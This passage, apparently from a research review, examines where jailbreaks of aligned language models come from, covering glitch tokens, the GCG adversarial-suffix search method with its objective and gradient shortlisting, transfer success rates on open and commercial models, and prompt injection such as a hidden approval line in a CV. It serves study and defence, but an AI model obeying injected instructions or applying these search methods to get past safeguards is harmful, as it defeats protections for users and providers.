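# Where jailbreaks of aligned language models come from, and where to mitigate them

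## What is a jailbreak, and what would make it an isolated bug?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, or a product built on one, to do what its safeguards should prevent. Companies that offer chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train the underlying models to refuse certain requests, including those for help with weapons or fraud. Users and researchers keep finding inputs that get past these refusals. Some are ordinary prose, such as a role-play in which the model speaks as a character without rules. Others are short strings of apparent nonsense found by automated search. A single string can work on many requests and on several companies' models.

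Jailbreak strings may exploit separate defects that engineers can find and remove one by one, or they may result from the ordinary way of training language models, so that blocking one string leaves the source of the others in place. The answer, which may differ between attacks, affects who can best mitigate jailbreaks: the company that trains a model, the companies that build products on it, or outside suppliers of protective software.

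### From text prediction to refusal

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and computes from the whole sequence a probability for every vocabulary entry as the next token. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this probability as

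p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of such terms, one for each of its tokens, and each term depends on everything before it, including the answer's own earlier tokens. An answer that has begun by complying is therefore likely to go on complying, because its opening words have become part of the input for the rest.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build these models. In pre-training, the model sees billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever it predicts badly. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained to behave in a particular way. Post-training then shapes its behaviour. In an example from *Adversarial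 Machine Learning*, by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), people write ideal answers for the model to imitate. Other people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning pushes the main model towards answers that score well. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model which requests to refuse. Researchers call the resulting model aligned, in the narrow sense that it is helpful and refuses harmful requests.

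A refusal is an output that safety training has made probable after certain inputs. The model usually keeps whatever ability to write the harmful answer it gained in pre-training. Zou and colleagues describe current alignment as an after-the-fact "repair" of models that can already produce harmful content, and NIST describes attackers as trying to recover capabilities that post-training has curbed.

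### How researchers describe and count jailbreaks

An adversarial suffix is a string, usually found by automated search, that an attacker adds to the end of an otherwise unchanged request. Older work uses the broader term "adversarial trigger" for any fixed string that changes a model's output on many inputs.

Such an attack is universal if it works on many different requests, but there is no agreed threshold for "many". Zou and colleagues, for example, reported success rates without setting a cut-off. They searched for one suffix over 25 harmful requests and then tried it on 100 others. It obtained answers to 98% of them from Vicuna-7B and 84% from Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was made for. Transfer matters because an attacker can run the search on an open-weight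 model and use the result against a commercial one.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how answers were judged. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request, and some cases needed a human judge. In their test of 388 requests on GPT-3.5, plain requests succeeded 1.8% of the time, and requests with one short suffix added succeeded 47.4% of the time. With the same model and family of attack, the rate rose to 86.6% when they counted a request as answered if any of several suffixes worked.

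### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Simon Willison's *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) distinguishes "jailbreak" from "prompt injection", terms that people often use interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the safeguards. In a prompt injection, text from an untrusted source hijacks an application that mixes it with the developer's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model treats the line as an order, so the victim is the recruiter, who is the user.

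The line between jailbreaking and prompt injection is not always clear. Willison objected that an earlier NIST taxonomy had classified jailbreaking as prompt injection. The 2025 edition calls a jailbreak a "direct prompting attack" and reserves "indirect prompt injection" for text that a third party plants, while noting that the same techniques can serve both. The distinction matters because a proof that prompt injection can't be eliminated would not by itself show the same of jailbreaks. David C argues that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection because a model has no built-in division between instructions and data, only a next token to predict. That argument is about whose text the model obeys, whereas a jailbroken model obeys the right person, its user, but agrees to produce something it shouldn't.

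### Glitch tokens: what an isolated bug looks like

An isolated bug is a fault confined to particular inputs or parts, which engineers can repair without leaving others of the same kind behind. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) documents an example in language models. While studying how GPT models arrange tokens in embedding space, Rumbelow and Watkins kept finding odd entries such as "StreamerBot" and " SolidGoldMagikarp". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it responded to other tokens with evasions or insults. They tested all 50,257 vocabulary entries on a GPT-3 model, retested the suspects on ChatGPT, and found 374 problem tokens. About 133 of these were "truly weird", and most of the rest were fragments of familiar words.

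Their tentative explanation was that the vocabulary came from scraped web text while the models were trained on a more carefully chosen collection, so a string could be in the vocabulary but hardly appear in training. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traced several of these glitch tokens to the back-end code of a shopping site and one to a Reddit username.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested the explanation more rigorously. Training barely changes the embedding of a token that never occurs in the training data, which leaves a recognisable mark in the model's parameters. In OLMo, whose training data is public, this mark correlated with how often each token appeared in that data. Comparing models gave stronger evidence. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, had 10 confirmed glitch tokens among 993 candidates. OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer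 but was trained on different data, had 178. Across the models tested, severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary.

Wider definitions give far larger counts. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, gathered 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, label a token a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By that test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 22,026 glitch tokens, or 17% of its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in the earlier Llama 3 8B. Counting characters is harder than repeating a word, so the larger figure probably includes many tokens that aren't neglected.

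Glitch tokens do fit the strict definition of an isolated bug well, though. Their cause is known, and there is a finite list of them, so an engineer can check every entry after a repair. Strings that caused problems in Claude 2.1 had no effect on the Claude 3 models, apparently because Anthropic had changed the tokenizer. The bug can return with a new release. GPT-4o had a new tokenizer with its own under-trained tokens, and Tang and colleagues cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The bug still counts as isolated because a developer can remove it from any one release.

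### The case that training itself is the source

The rival hypothesis comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) attributes this to patterns in the training data that predict the right label very well but are brittle and mean nothing to people. A classifier that relies on these patterns is doing what its training rewarded. People call the result an error because they think it should rely on other patterns.

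For language models, "ordinary training" could mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

The source may be the text data. Ordinary documents contain patterns in format and style that strongly affect the text that follows, and a jailbreak suffix may be a compressed version of a pattern that accompanies compliant answers. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) tests a similar idea by looking for meaningful features in jailbreak suffixes.

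It may instead be the safety training. NIST, following earlier work, distinguishes competing objectives from mismatched generalisation. Objectives compete when the training to follow instructions conflicts with the training to refuse. Generalisation is mismatched when the model can understand an input that safety training didn't cover, such as a request in a rare language.

The source may instead be how the network has learned to use attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs some earlier tokens more heavily than others as it computes the next. A suffix could draw that weight away from the harmful request, so that whatever normally triggers a refusal has little effect. Cleaner text would not obviously help if this were the cause.

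### Observations that would tell them apart

The universality of a suffix is evidence against a bug tied to particular requests, but it doesn't rule out a bug in one part of the model. If a suffix works on 100 unrelated requests, the fault cannot be a gap in the safety training around one topic. But a single defect in whatever produces refusals would let one suffix work on every subject, and glitch tokens also cause trouble in many different prompts. A suffix that worked on only a handful of similar requests would be evidence for an isolated bug.

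Transfer between separately trained models is better evidence, provided that the models really are separate. Land and Bartolo confirmed that " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a glitch token in both GPT-J and Phi-2. These are independent models, but they share the glitch token because both reuse GPT-2's tokenizer. Transfer can also occur because one model learned from another. Zou and colleagues made their suffixes on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and they warn that this may account for the high success rate on GPT-3.5. They also argue that transfer to models from different developers suggests a weakness common to models trained on similar sources. A clean experiment would use models with different tokenizers and no common ancestor, and would vary the training data while holding the rest fixed, much as the comparison of GPT-NeoX and OLMo did for glitch tokens. If transfer vanished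 under those conditions, the hypothesis that the cause is common text data would be weakened. The view that each model's own safety training leaves gaps would be weakened less, since those gaps need not coincide.

Whether people can read a suffix is a poor guide to whether it carries meaning for the model. Zou and colleagues found that part of one suffix read like an instruction matching the goal of their search, while part of another had no such structure, and the features that Ilyas and colleagues describe are unintelligible to people by definition. Testing for meaning requires measuring how the suffix affects the model's internal activity or its answers to harmless requests. The hypotheses predict very different results here, at least if we take glitch tokens as the example of an isolated bug. A glitch token causes trouble because the model has learned almost nothing about it, so the analogy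 holds if suffixes work mainly through such neglected tokens and fails if they activate patterns that the model learned well and uses elsewhere.

Recurrence after repair is the hardest test to pass by accident. By 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins had reported that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched, though a related model still misbehaved. Zou and colleagues expected their published examples to stop working once they had told the companies, but doubted that this would solve the underlying problem. To test for an isolated bug, a researcher has to repair the supposed cause, not just block known examples, and then search again with at least the same effort. If new attacks of the same kind turn up as easily as before, that is evidence against the isolated-bug hypothesis for that kind of attack. Repeated failure to find any, despite determined searches, would be evidence against the claim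 that ordinary training makes such attacks unavoidable. That failure is harder to establish because nobody can check every possible string. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 10⁴⁵ strings, whereas a glitch-token audit has to check only 32,000 entries.

The tests apply to one kind of attack at a time, so the answer can differ between jailbreaks. For example, Land and Bartolo mention that under-trained tokens might help an attacker get past a model's safeguards. Such an attack would be a bug in the narrow sense even if role-play attacks came from competing objectives.

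### Where a repair can sit

There are five main places to act against jailbreaks. The provider is the company that trains the model and offers it to others, and the deployer is whoever builds a product or service on it.

| Place | Who acts | What can change there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider | The knowledge and patterns that the model acquires |
| Safety training | Provider | Which requests the model refuses, and in how many guises |
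| Provider's filters | Provider | Which inputs reach the model and which outputs leave it |
| Deployer's product | Deployer | The instructions, data, tools and permissions around the model |
| Third-party filter | Outside supplier, on behalf of a deployer or provider | Which exchanges go through, by a check independent of the provider |

Each mitigation has drawbacks. Removing harmful text from the training data can keep a dangerous ability from forming, but NIST warns that it may also make the model worse at recognising harmful content. Filters are separate checks, often trained classifiers, that can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. A deployer can assume that the model will sometimes produce malicious output, and design the product so that the model has no access to anything that would make such output dangerous. David C advises buyers to distrust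 outside products whose suppliers promise to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their products reduce the risk. Defence in depth combines several imperfect layers, which can be stronger together than any one of them. With an open-weight model, however, the user can leave the filters out and can retrain the model to undo its refusals.

Knowing where a fault comes from helps identify which of these places is promising. If jailbreaks are isolated bugs, listing known cases and patching them quickly may be enough. If they come from the text data, patching the safety training leaves the cause in place, and a filter will face new attacks indefinitely. But the best place for a repair need not be where the fault arose, as glitch tokens also show. They arise inside the provider's development process. Tang and colleagues first tried a repair close to the cause, deleting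 the tokenizer rules that assemble the glitch tokens. This fixed 37% and 41% of them in two models, but it broke so many normal tokens built by the same rules that the total number of faults rose. Their alternative leaves the tokenizer and model unchanged and replaces each known glitch token with an equivalent sequence of normal tokens just before the input reaches the model. Across ten models, it fixed 85% of glitch tokens without harming any normal token, 14 percentage points better than the best competing method.

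The swap requires a complete list of bad tokens in advance. No such list exists for jailbreaks, so a fix outside the model has to detect new attacks. Wherever jailbreaks come from, the choice of where to mitigate them also depends on access and cost. A deployer who rents a closed model cannot retrain it and can only add filters or change the product's design.

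## How are universal adversarial suffixes found, and how far do they carry?

Automated search can produce new jailbreak strings faster than anyone could list them. The technique predates aligned chatbots. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short token sequences that, added to any text, would push a model towards a chosen output. They tested them on classifiers, question-answering models and GPT-2, an early text generator.

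### Triggers before aligned chatbots

One of the classifiers judged whether film reviews were favourable. Placing three unrelated words in front of every favourable review cut its accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Other classifiers read pairs of sentences from a dataset called SNLI and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Adding the single word "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one model label as contradictions 99.43% of the pairs in which that sentence did follow. Wallace and colleagues had used two models in the search, but the word also worked on a third they had held back, whose accuracy on such pairs fell from 90.88% to 0.5%.

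The question-answering models picked their answers out of a paragraph, and triggers added to that paragraph made the attacked model return a planted answer to 44–48% of questions asking who, when or where. On three models that the search hadn't used, the same triggers succeeded between 4% and 31% of the time. A six-token string led the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write explicitly racist text in 63% of 100 samples, and a version three times as large did so 58% of the time. GPT-2 had no safety training, so strings that steer a model across many inputs can exist even in models that were never trained to refuse.

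For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues traced the triggers to the training data. They ranked words by their pointwise mutual information with each label,

PMI(w, y) = log [ p(w, y) / (p(w) p(y)) ],

which is high when word w appears with label y more often than chance would predict. The trigger words ranked near the top, and "nobody" came first. Then they worked in the other direction. They took high-ranking words for "contradiction" straight from the dataset, with no search at all, and put them in front of sentences that did follow. Accuracy fell to between 1.45% and 3.77%. The dataset may also explain where triggers failed. They rarely made a model conclude wrongly that one sentence followed from another. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models associate that label with words shared by the two sentences, which a fixed string can't supply for every pair.

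Patterns in the data only partly explained the question-answering triggers. One trigger included "because", the word most typical of the text around answers to "why" questions. But other trigger words never occurred near the relevant answers, and strings built only from typical words did little better than the planted answer alone. The models' behavior explained more. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded 96–100% of the time, which suggests that the models were matching answers to the question word and neglecting the rest. They had no comparable explanation for the GPT-2 string, which they called nonsensical.

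### Searching for an agreeable opening

Zou and colleagues adapted this kind of search to aligned models in 2023, under the name greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. They first had to decide what the search should aim for. A harmful answer can take many forms and belongs to one request, so a search for one exact answer would be both too strict and too narrow. They aimed only at the opening, in which the model agrees to help, and relied on the tendency of an answer that has begun by complying to continue that way. Let xⱼ be one of several harmful requests, yⱼ an agreeing opening for it and s the suffix. The search tries to minimise

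L(s) = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | xⱼ, s).

Each term is small when the model gives the agreeing opening a high probability. Adding the terms favours universal suffixes, because a string that works on one request but fails on the others gets a high total.

The harder problem is that tokens are discrete. Training can adjust a model's parameters by tiny amounts, but a suffix search has to replace whole tokens. Testing every possible replacement is slow. With a ten-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 320,000 possible single-token changes, and testing each one means running the model on every request.

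Gradients help because the model converts tokens to embeddings, and L changes smoothly as an embedding changes. One backward calculation through the network gives the slope of L at each position in the suffix. From that slope, the search can estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. Replacing a token with embedding e by one with embedding e′ changes L by roughly

(e′ − e) · ∇ₑL.

The estimate is crude because it extrapolates from an infinitesimal change to the replacement of a whole token. GCG therefore uses it only to shortlist swaps, then measures the true value of L for a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. Computing the estimate requires the model's parameters, so attackers run GCG on open-weight models.

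The gradient may matter less than the method's name implies. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, replaced the gradient-based suggestions with random ones and kept everything else the same. On a small open model, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the original about 25%. The paper tested prompt injection, so the result may not hold for jailbreaks, but it suggests that working strings are common enough to find without a gradient.

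On the models it attacked directly, GCG did much better than earlier searches. AutoPrompt, a similar method that chooses in advance which position to change at each step, produced a suffix that worked on 35% of unseen requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, against 84% for GCG. Since the model was the same, a low success rate may reflect a weak search as much as a robust model. Separate GCG searches for 100 individual requests to Llama 2 succeeded 56% of the time, whereas a single suffix optimized for 25 requests together worked on 88% of them. The sets of requests differed, so the comparison is loose, but this result would be odd if each suffix exploited a gap specific to its own request.

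### From open models to commercial ones

Zou and colleagues then tried their suffixes on commercial models they had not used in the search. In the table below, the "one suffix" column shows results for a string made using Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models. The last column counts a request as answered if any of several suffixes worked.

| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
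|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Zou and colleagues tested PaLM 2, a Google model, more strictly than the others, sampling eight answers to each prompt and counting the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. The Claude figures may partly reflect a content filter that seemed to screen prompts in Anthropic's chat interface before they reached the model.

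It is unclear why results for the same string ranged from 1.8% to 47.4%. Zou and colleagues noted that newer models seemed to resist better, but they hesitated to credit alignment because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. They proposed training similar models on the outputs of Claude and GPT-4, then testing whether suffixes made on those models transfer better to the originals. They also reported transfer between models with quite different tokenizers, which is evidence against glitch tokens as the general cause, since those are specific to a tokenizer.

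The obvious defence was adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right response to each attack. This is the most effective known defence in image recognition, but it takes a lot of computation and makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. Zou and colleagues did not know whether it would work better for language models, whether more of the usual alignment training would partly solve the problem, or whether developers could prevent the problem during pre-training.

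### Transfer that failed

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They made three triggers with each combination of source models and used a separate model, Llama Guard, to judge the answers. They measured the increase in attack success rate over the same requests without a trigger, so a model that complied anyway would not count as jailbroken.

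Suffixes made on Vicuna and Guanaco produced no average increase in attack success rate on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Making them on the more resistant models didn't improve transfer. Suffixes didn't transfer even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and those made on the larger version raised its own rate by only four points on average. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

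Developers had trained the resistant models for safety by preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Other models had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. Both kinds look safe in ordinary use, but triggers worked sooner and more often on the models trained only by imitation, and the triggers that worked on those models also worked on requests from quite different areas, such as hate speech.

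The most informative case is a model that Meade and colleagues built by fine-tuning the base model of Llama-2-7B on conversations that included answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the version that Meta had aligned. Without a trigger, their model gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks, while Llama-2-7B-Chat gave none. The search for triggers quickly found strings that worked on their model, but was slow and unreliable on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The two models share an architecture and pre-training, so the difference must come from the training that followed. The comparison doesn't isolate preference optimisation, because Meta's training differed in other ways, including the examples it used.

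The gap between this result and the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported on Llama-2-7B-Chat may be due to the two groups' different requests and judges, or to variation between searches, which Meade and colleagues found to be large on the resistant models. Some searches had made no progress when they reached their 24-hour limit. Meade and colleagues therefore claimed only that GCG does not reliably find transferable triggers, not that such triggers don't exist. They asked future researchers to report how many searches they ran and on how many models they tested the results.

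### One request, one model, most requests

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024) shows how much the number of searches matters. It describes 50 suffixes made on Llama 2, each for a single harmful request, with nothing in the objective to encourage universality. The best one still worked on 92% of all the requests tested. Others reached 86% on Mistral, 56% on Vicuna and 50% on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

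These are the best of 50, whereas Meade and colleagues averaged over three. Both studies can be right if strong suffixes are uncommon. For illustration, if one search in 50 yielded a highly universal string, three searches would find at least one about 6% of the time, and 50 searches about 64% of the time. The best string matters most to an attacker, who can simply copy it. The average is more useful for learning what a typical search reveals about a model.

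Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, examined more than 1,000 suffixes on Gemma 2, each optimized on a single request. Most worked on over 2% of the harmful requests tested, and the strongest on 20–60%. Universality is a matter of degree, and cut-offs of 10% and 50% would select very different sets of suffixes.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four open models. Some requests could be jailbroken with many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others. Across 990,000 combinations per model, similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained at most 4.8% of the variation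 in success, so a suffix made for a request about fraud, for example, is not much more likely to work on other requests about fraud than on requests about weapons. The suffix's effect on the model's internal activity did predict success.

### Suffix attacks in 2025 and 2026

Results vary widely in recent tests on open models, largely depending on the model under attack. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) made suffixes on five open models of about 7 billion parameters and tried each set on all five. Suffixes made on other models never worked on Llama 2 but worked on 52–73% of requests to Vicuna. Those figures count a request as answered if either of two versions of the prompt succeeded. With one version alone, the range for Vicuna drops to 15–25%. The suffixes that worked best on Vicuna came from Llama 2. Ball and colleagues similarly found that suffixes made on Llama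 3.2, the more resistant model, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did to Llama.

The success of direct attacks, in which the search uses the target's own parameters, also varies. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) report success rates of 62.6% on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on a Llama model with 1 billion, and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion. They attribute the decline to size, but the models come from three developers with different training methods. The searches were also fairly short to save computing time, which may have limited the attack on the largest model most. Their comparison of scoring methods is more reliable. Counting every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success raised the rate on the smallest model from 62.6% to 93.3%, and many older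 figures rely on this kind of scoring.

Llama 3 also resisted the standard method, which had a success rate of only 2% in *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. A modified attack in the same paper had a success rate of over 56%. The 2% therefore measured how well one search procedure worked, and would have been a poor estimate of the model's robustness.

For more recent commercial models, the best evidence comes from prompt injection. Hofer and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to create strings that made an AI agent carry out a planted instruction, such as sending an email, and kept only cases in which the attack had worked on that model. The strings still succeeded 22–36% of the time on other Qwen models, including one with 235 billion parameters, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, strings made to work across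 tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time. A different automated attack worked better on GPT-5. In it, another model wrote readable instructions and refined them using GPT-5's responses. These instructions succeeded in almost 5% of attempts and at least once in 30% of the test cases.

Older commercial models remain vulnerable to adversarial suffixes. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) reported that strings derived from attacks on three small open models got GPT-4o to give harmful answers to 45% of requests, counting a request as a success if any of several samples worked.

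None of these numbers reliably estimates the success rate on today's frontier systems. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. A success rate on a 7-billion-parameter model with weaker safety training probably overstates how well the same string would work on a leading commercial product, which may also have filters around it. Transfer rates on closed models can also understate their vulnerability, because outsiders can't run the gradient search without access to the parameters and have to test strings made on other models. A transfer rate below 2% shows that those strings rarely work, but not how well a direct search would do. Meade and colleagues declined to draw conclusions from closed models because a provider may have blocked the known attacks or added filters without announcing it.

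### What universality and transfer show about origin

A suffix made for one request can work on most others, and it hardly matters how similar the requests are in meaning, so these suffixes are not exploiting gaps in safety training on particular subjects. Even thousands of different suffixes could all exploit a single fault in whatever mechanism produces refusals.

Universality need not come from safety training. GPT-2 had none, and image classifiers show a similar weakness. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single, nearly invisible patterns that made a network misclassify most natural images, and the patterns also worked on other networks. They inferred that the boundaries between classes have a regular geometry that one pattern can exploit across many images. Language models probably had a similar weakness before they were trained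 to refuse. The analogy is imperfect because those patterns only change a label, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a long and coherent answer.

Transfer is weaker evidence for a common origin than the 2023 results suggested. In the tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, no string made on another model worked on Llama 2, which learned from broadly similar text. Some should have worked if patterns in ordinary text were enough to make a suffix work. Strings from every source worked on Vicuna, by contrast, so those successes are better evidence of a weakness in Vicuna than of anything the models share. The imitation of Llama 2 also suggests that shared text isn't enough, since two models with the same pre-training differed sharply in how easily triggers broke them. Safety training clearly has a large effect on whether a suffix works. The most plausible reading so far is that general training lets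 odd strings steer models, and safety training determines how much steering it takes to overcome a refusal.

The first half of that reading still lacks the kind of evidence Wallace and colleagues had for SNLI. They identified the pattern in the training data, chose words that fitted it without running any search, and showed that those words worked as triggers. An equivalent test for jailbreaks would use patterns in ordinary text to predict which suffixes will work.

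## Do suffixes exploit features learned from ordinary data?

Some jailbreak suffixes seem to exploit patterns that models learned from ordinary text, but researchers have demonstrated this for only a few. The evidence is much stronger for image recognition.

### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. In a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

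E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is also robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that is not robust helps a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its meaning with a change too small for people to notice.

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether real classifiers rely on such features. They altered each training image very slightly so that a normally trained classifier would put it in a particular wrong class, then labelled it with that class. The wrong class depended only on the right one, so every dog might become a "cat" and every cat a "deer". The resulting dataset looks entirely mislabelled to a person. They trained a new classifier only on this dataset and tested it on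 ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It got 43.7% of them right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data. When they instead chose each wrong class at random, the new classifier got 63.3% right.

A person who learned from these images would call every dog a cat. The new classifier can only have learned the right answers from the tiny alterations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of each class. If the alterations had only exploited a quirk of the original classifier, the new one would have learned to detect that quirk, which would not have helped it classify ordinary photographs. This result is the main evidence against treating adversarial examples as bugs.

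Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained classifier. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier that was accurate and considerably more resistant to attack. The same training method can therefore produce a fragile or a fairly robust classifier, depending on the data.

Their explanation also covers why attacks transfer between networks. They trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned most from those images were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made on the original network. Attacks seem to transfer when networks have learned the same fragile features.

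### Adversarial examples that do behave like bugs

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to respond. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters independently reproduced the result with mislabelled images. The disagreement was about how to interpret that result.

Goh (*Robust Feature Leakage*, 2019) pointed out that pushing an image towards "cat" might add faint traces of ordinary, visible cat features, and that a new classifier could learn from those instead of from fragile patterns. He trained a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy after learning from the randomly mislabelled images, so visible features explain part of the 63.3% result. With the fixed scheme of wrong labels it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing.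 The 43.7% result from the fixed scheme is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% that classifiers can learn from fragile patterns.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a classifier can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. He trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and trained a new network on those images with the first network's wrong answers as labels. The new network classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. Wallace saw this as a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, because the mistakes reflect what the original network had learned.

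Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that distillation supports their case. A network that mistakes a horse in a field for a frog may have learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs. That association is unreliable but often correct, so a new network can benefit from learning it. If the first network's features were useless on ordinary images, the new network would learn nothing helpful from them.

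Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, then searched for alterations that would fool one network without fooling ten others trained for the same task. They fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but newly trained networks only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled new networks 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the experiment with mislabelled images altered in this way, the new classifier got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right. It gave the shifted, wrong label 75.9% of the time, as a person trained on the same images would. These adversarial examples were bugs in a single network and contained no useful information about real photographs. The result also weakens Wallace's explanation, because a trained network had again determined the labels but the new network learned nothing about the right answers from them.

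Nakkiran also trained a fragile network on data that contained no fragile patterns. The task was to distinguish almost entirely black images from almost entirely white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A network trained until it memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on nearly every test image when each pixel moved by 0.01. A simple rule would have tolerated changes of 0.9, and stopping the training early gave a robust network. The cause was overfitting, in which a model fits accidental details of its training set, such as the wrong labels here.

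Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had meant to claim only that fixing bugs won't remove the vulnerability while models rely on fragile but useful patterns, not that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. Whether an attack exploits a bug or a useful feature depends on how the attacker searches. If language models behave the same way, suffixes that transfer widely are more likely to exploit useful features, and some that work on only one model may exploit bugs.

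People can sometimes see the fragile patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical response, accepts that the patterns are useful for prediction and more than a product of overfitting. It also cites an experiment in which, for most of the adversarial images they saw, people guessed the label a computer would give at rates well above chance.

### Suffixes learned from harmless answers

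Zhao, Li and colleagues came close to the missing test for jailbreaks in *Unleashing the Unseen*, which starts from patterns in harmless text. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 harmless requests in a fixed style, either as poems or as structured lists, and used GPT-4 to remove anything harmful. For each style, they then searched for one suffix that would make a model give the styled answers to the plain requests. The objective is nearly the same as in GCG, but the targets are whole styled answers instead of openings that agree to the request, and the search uses no harmful requests or answers.

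The experiments used both token suffixes and embedding suffixes. A token suffix consists of real vocabulary entries, so anyone can type it into a chat window. An embedding suffix is a sequence of vectors that need not match any token, so only someone who runs the model directly can insert one. Embedding suffixes are easier to optimise, because the search can adjust the vectors smoothly, and they are usually stronger. However, they are weaker evidence about ordinary jailbreaks, because there may be no text that has the same effect.

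Zhao and colleagues tested each suffix on 500 other harmless requests, to see whether it produced the intended style, and on 520 harmful ones. GPT-4-turbo judged the answers.

| Suffix | Llama 2: intended style | Llama 2: harmful answers | Mistral: intended style | Mistral: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
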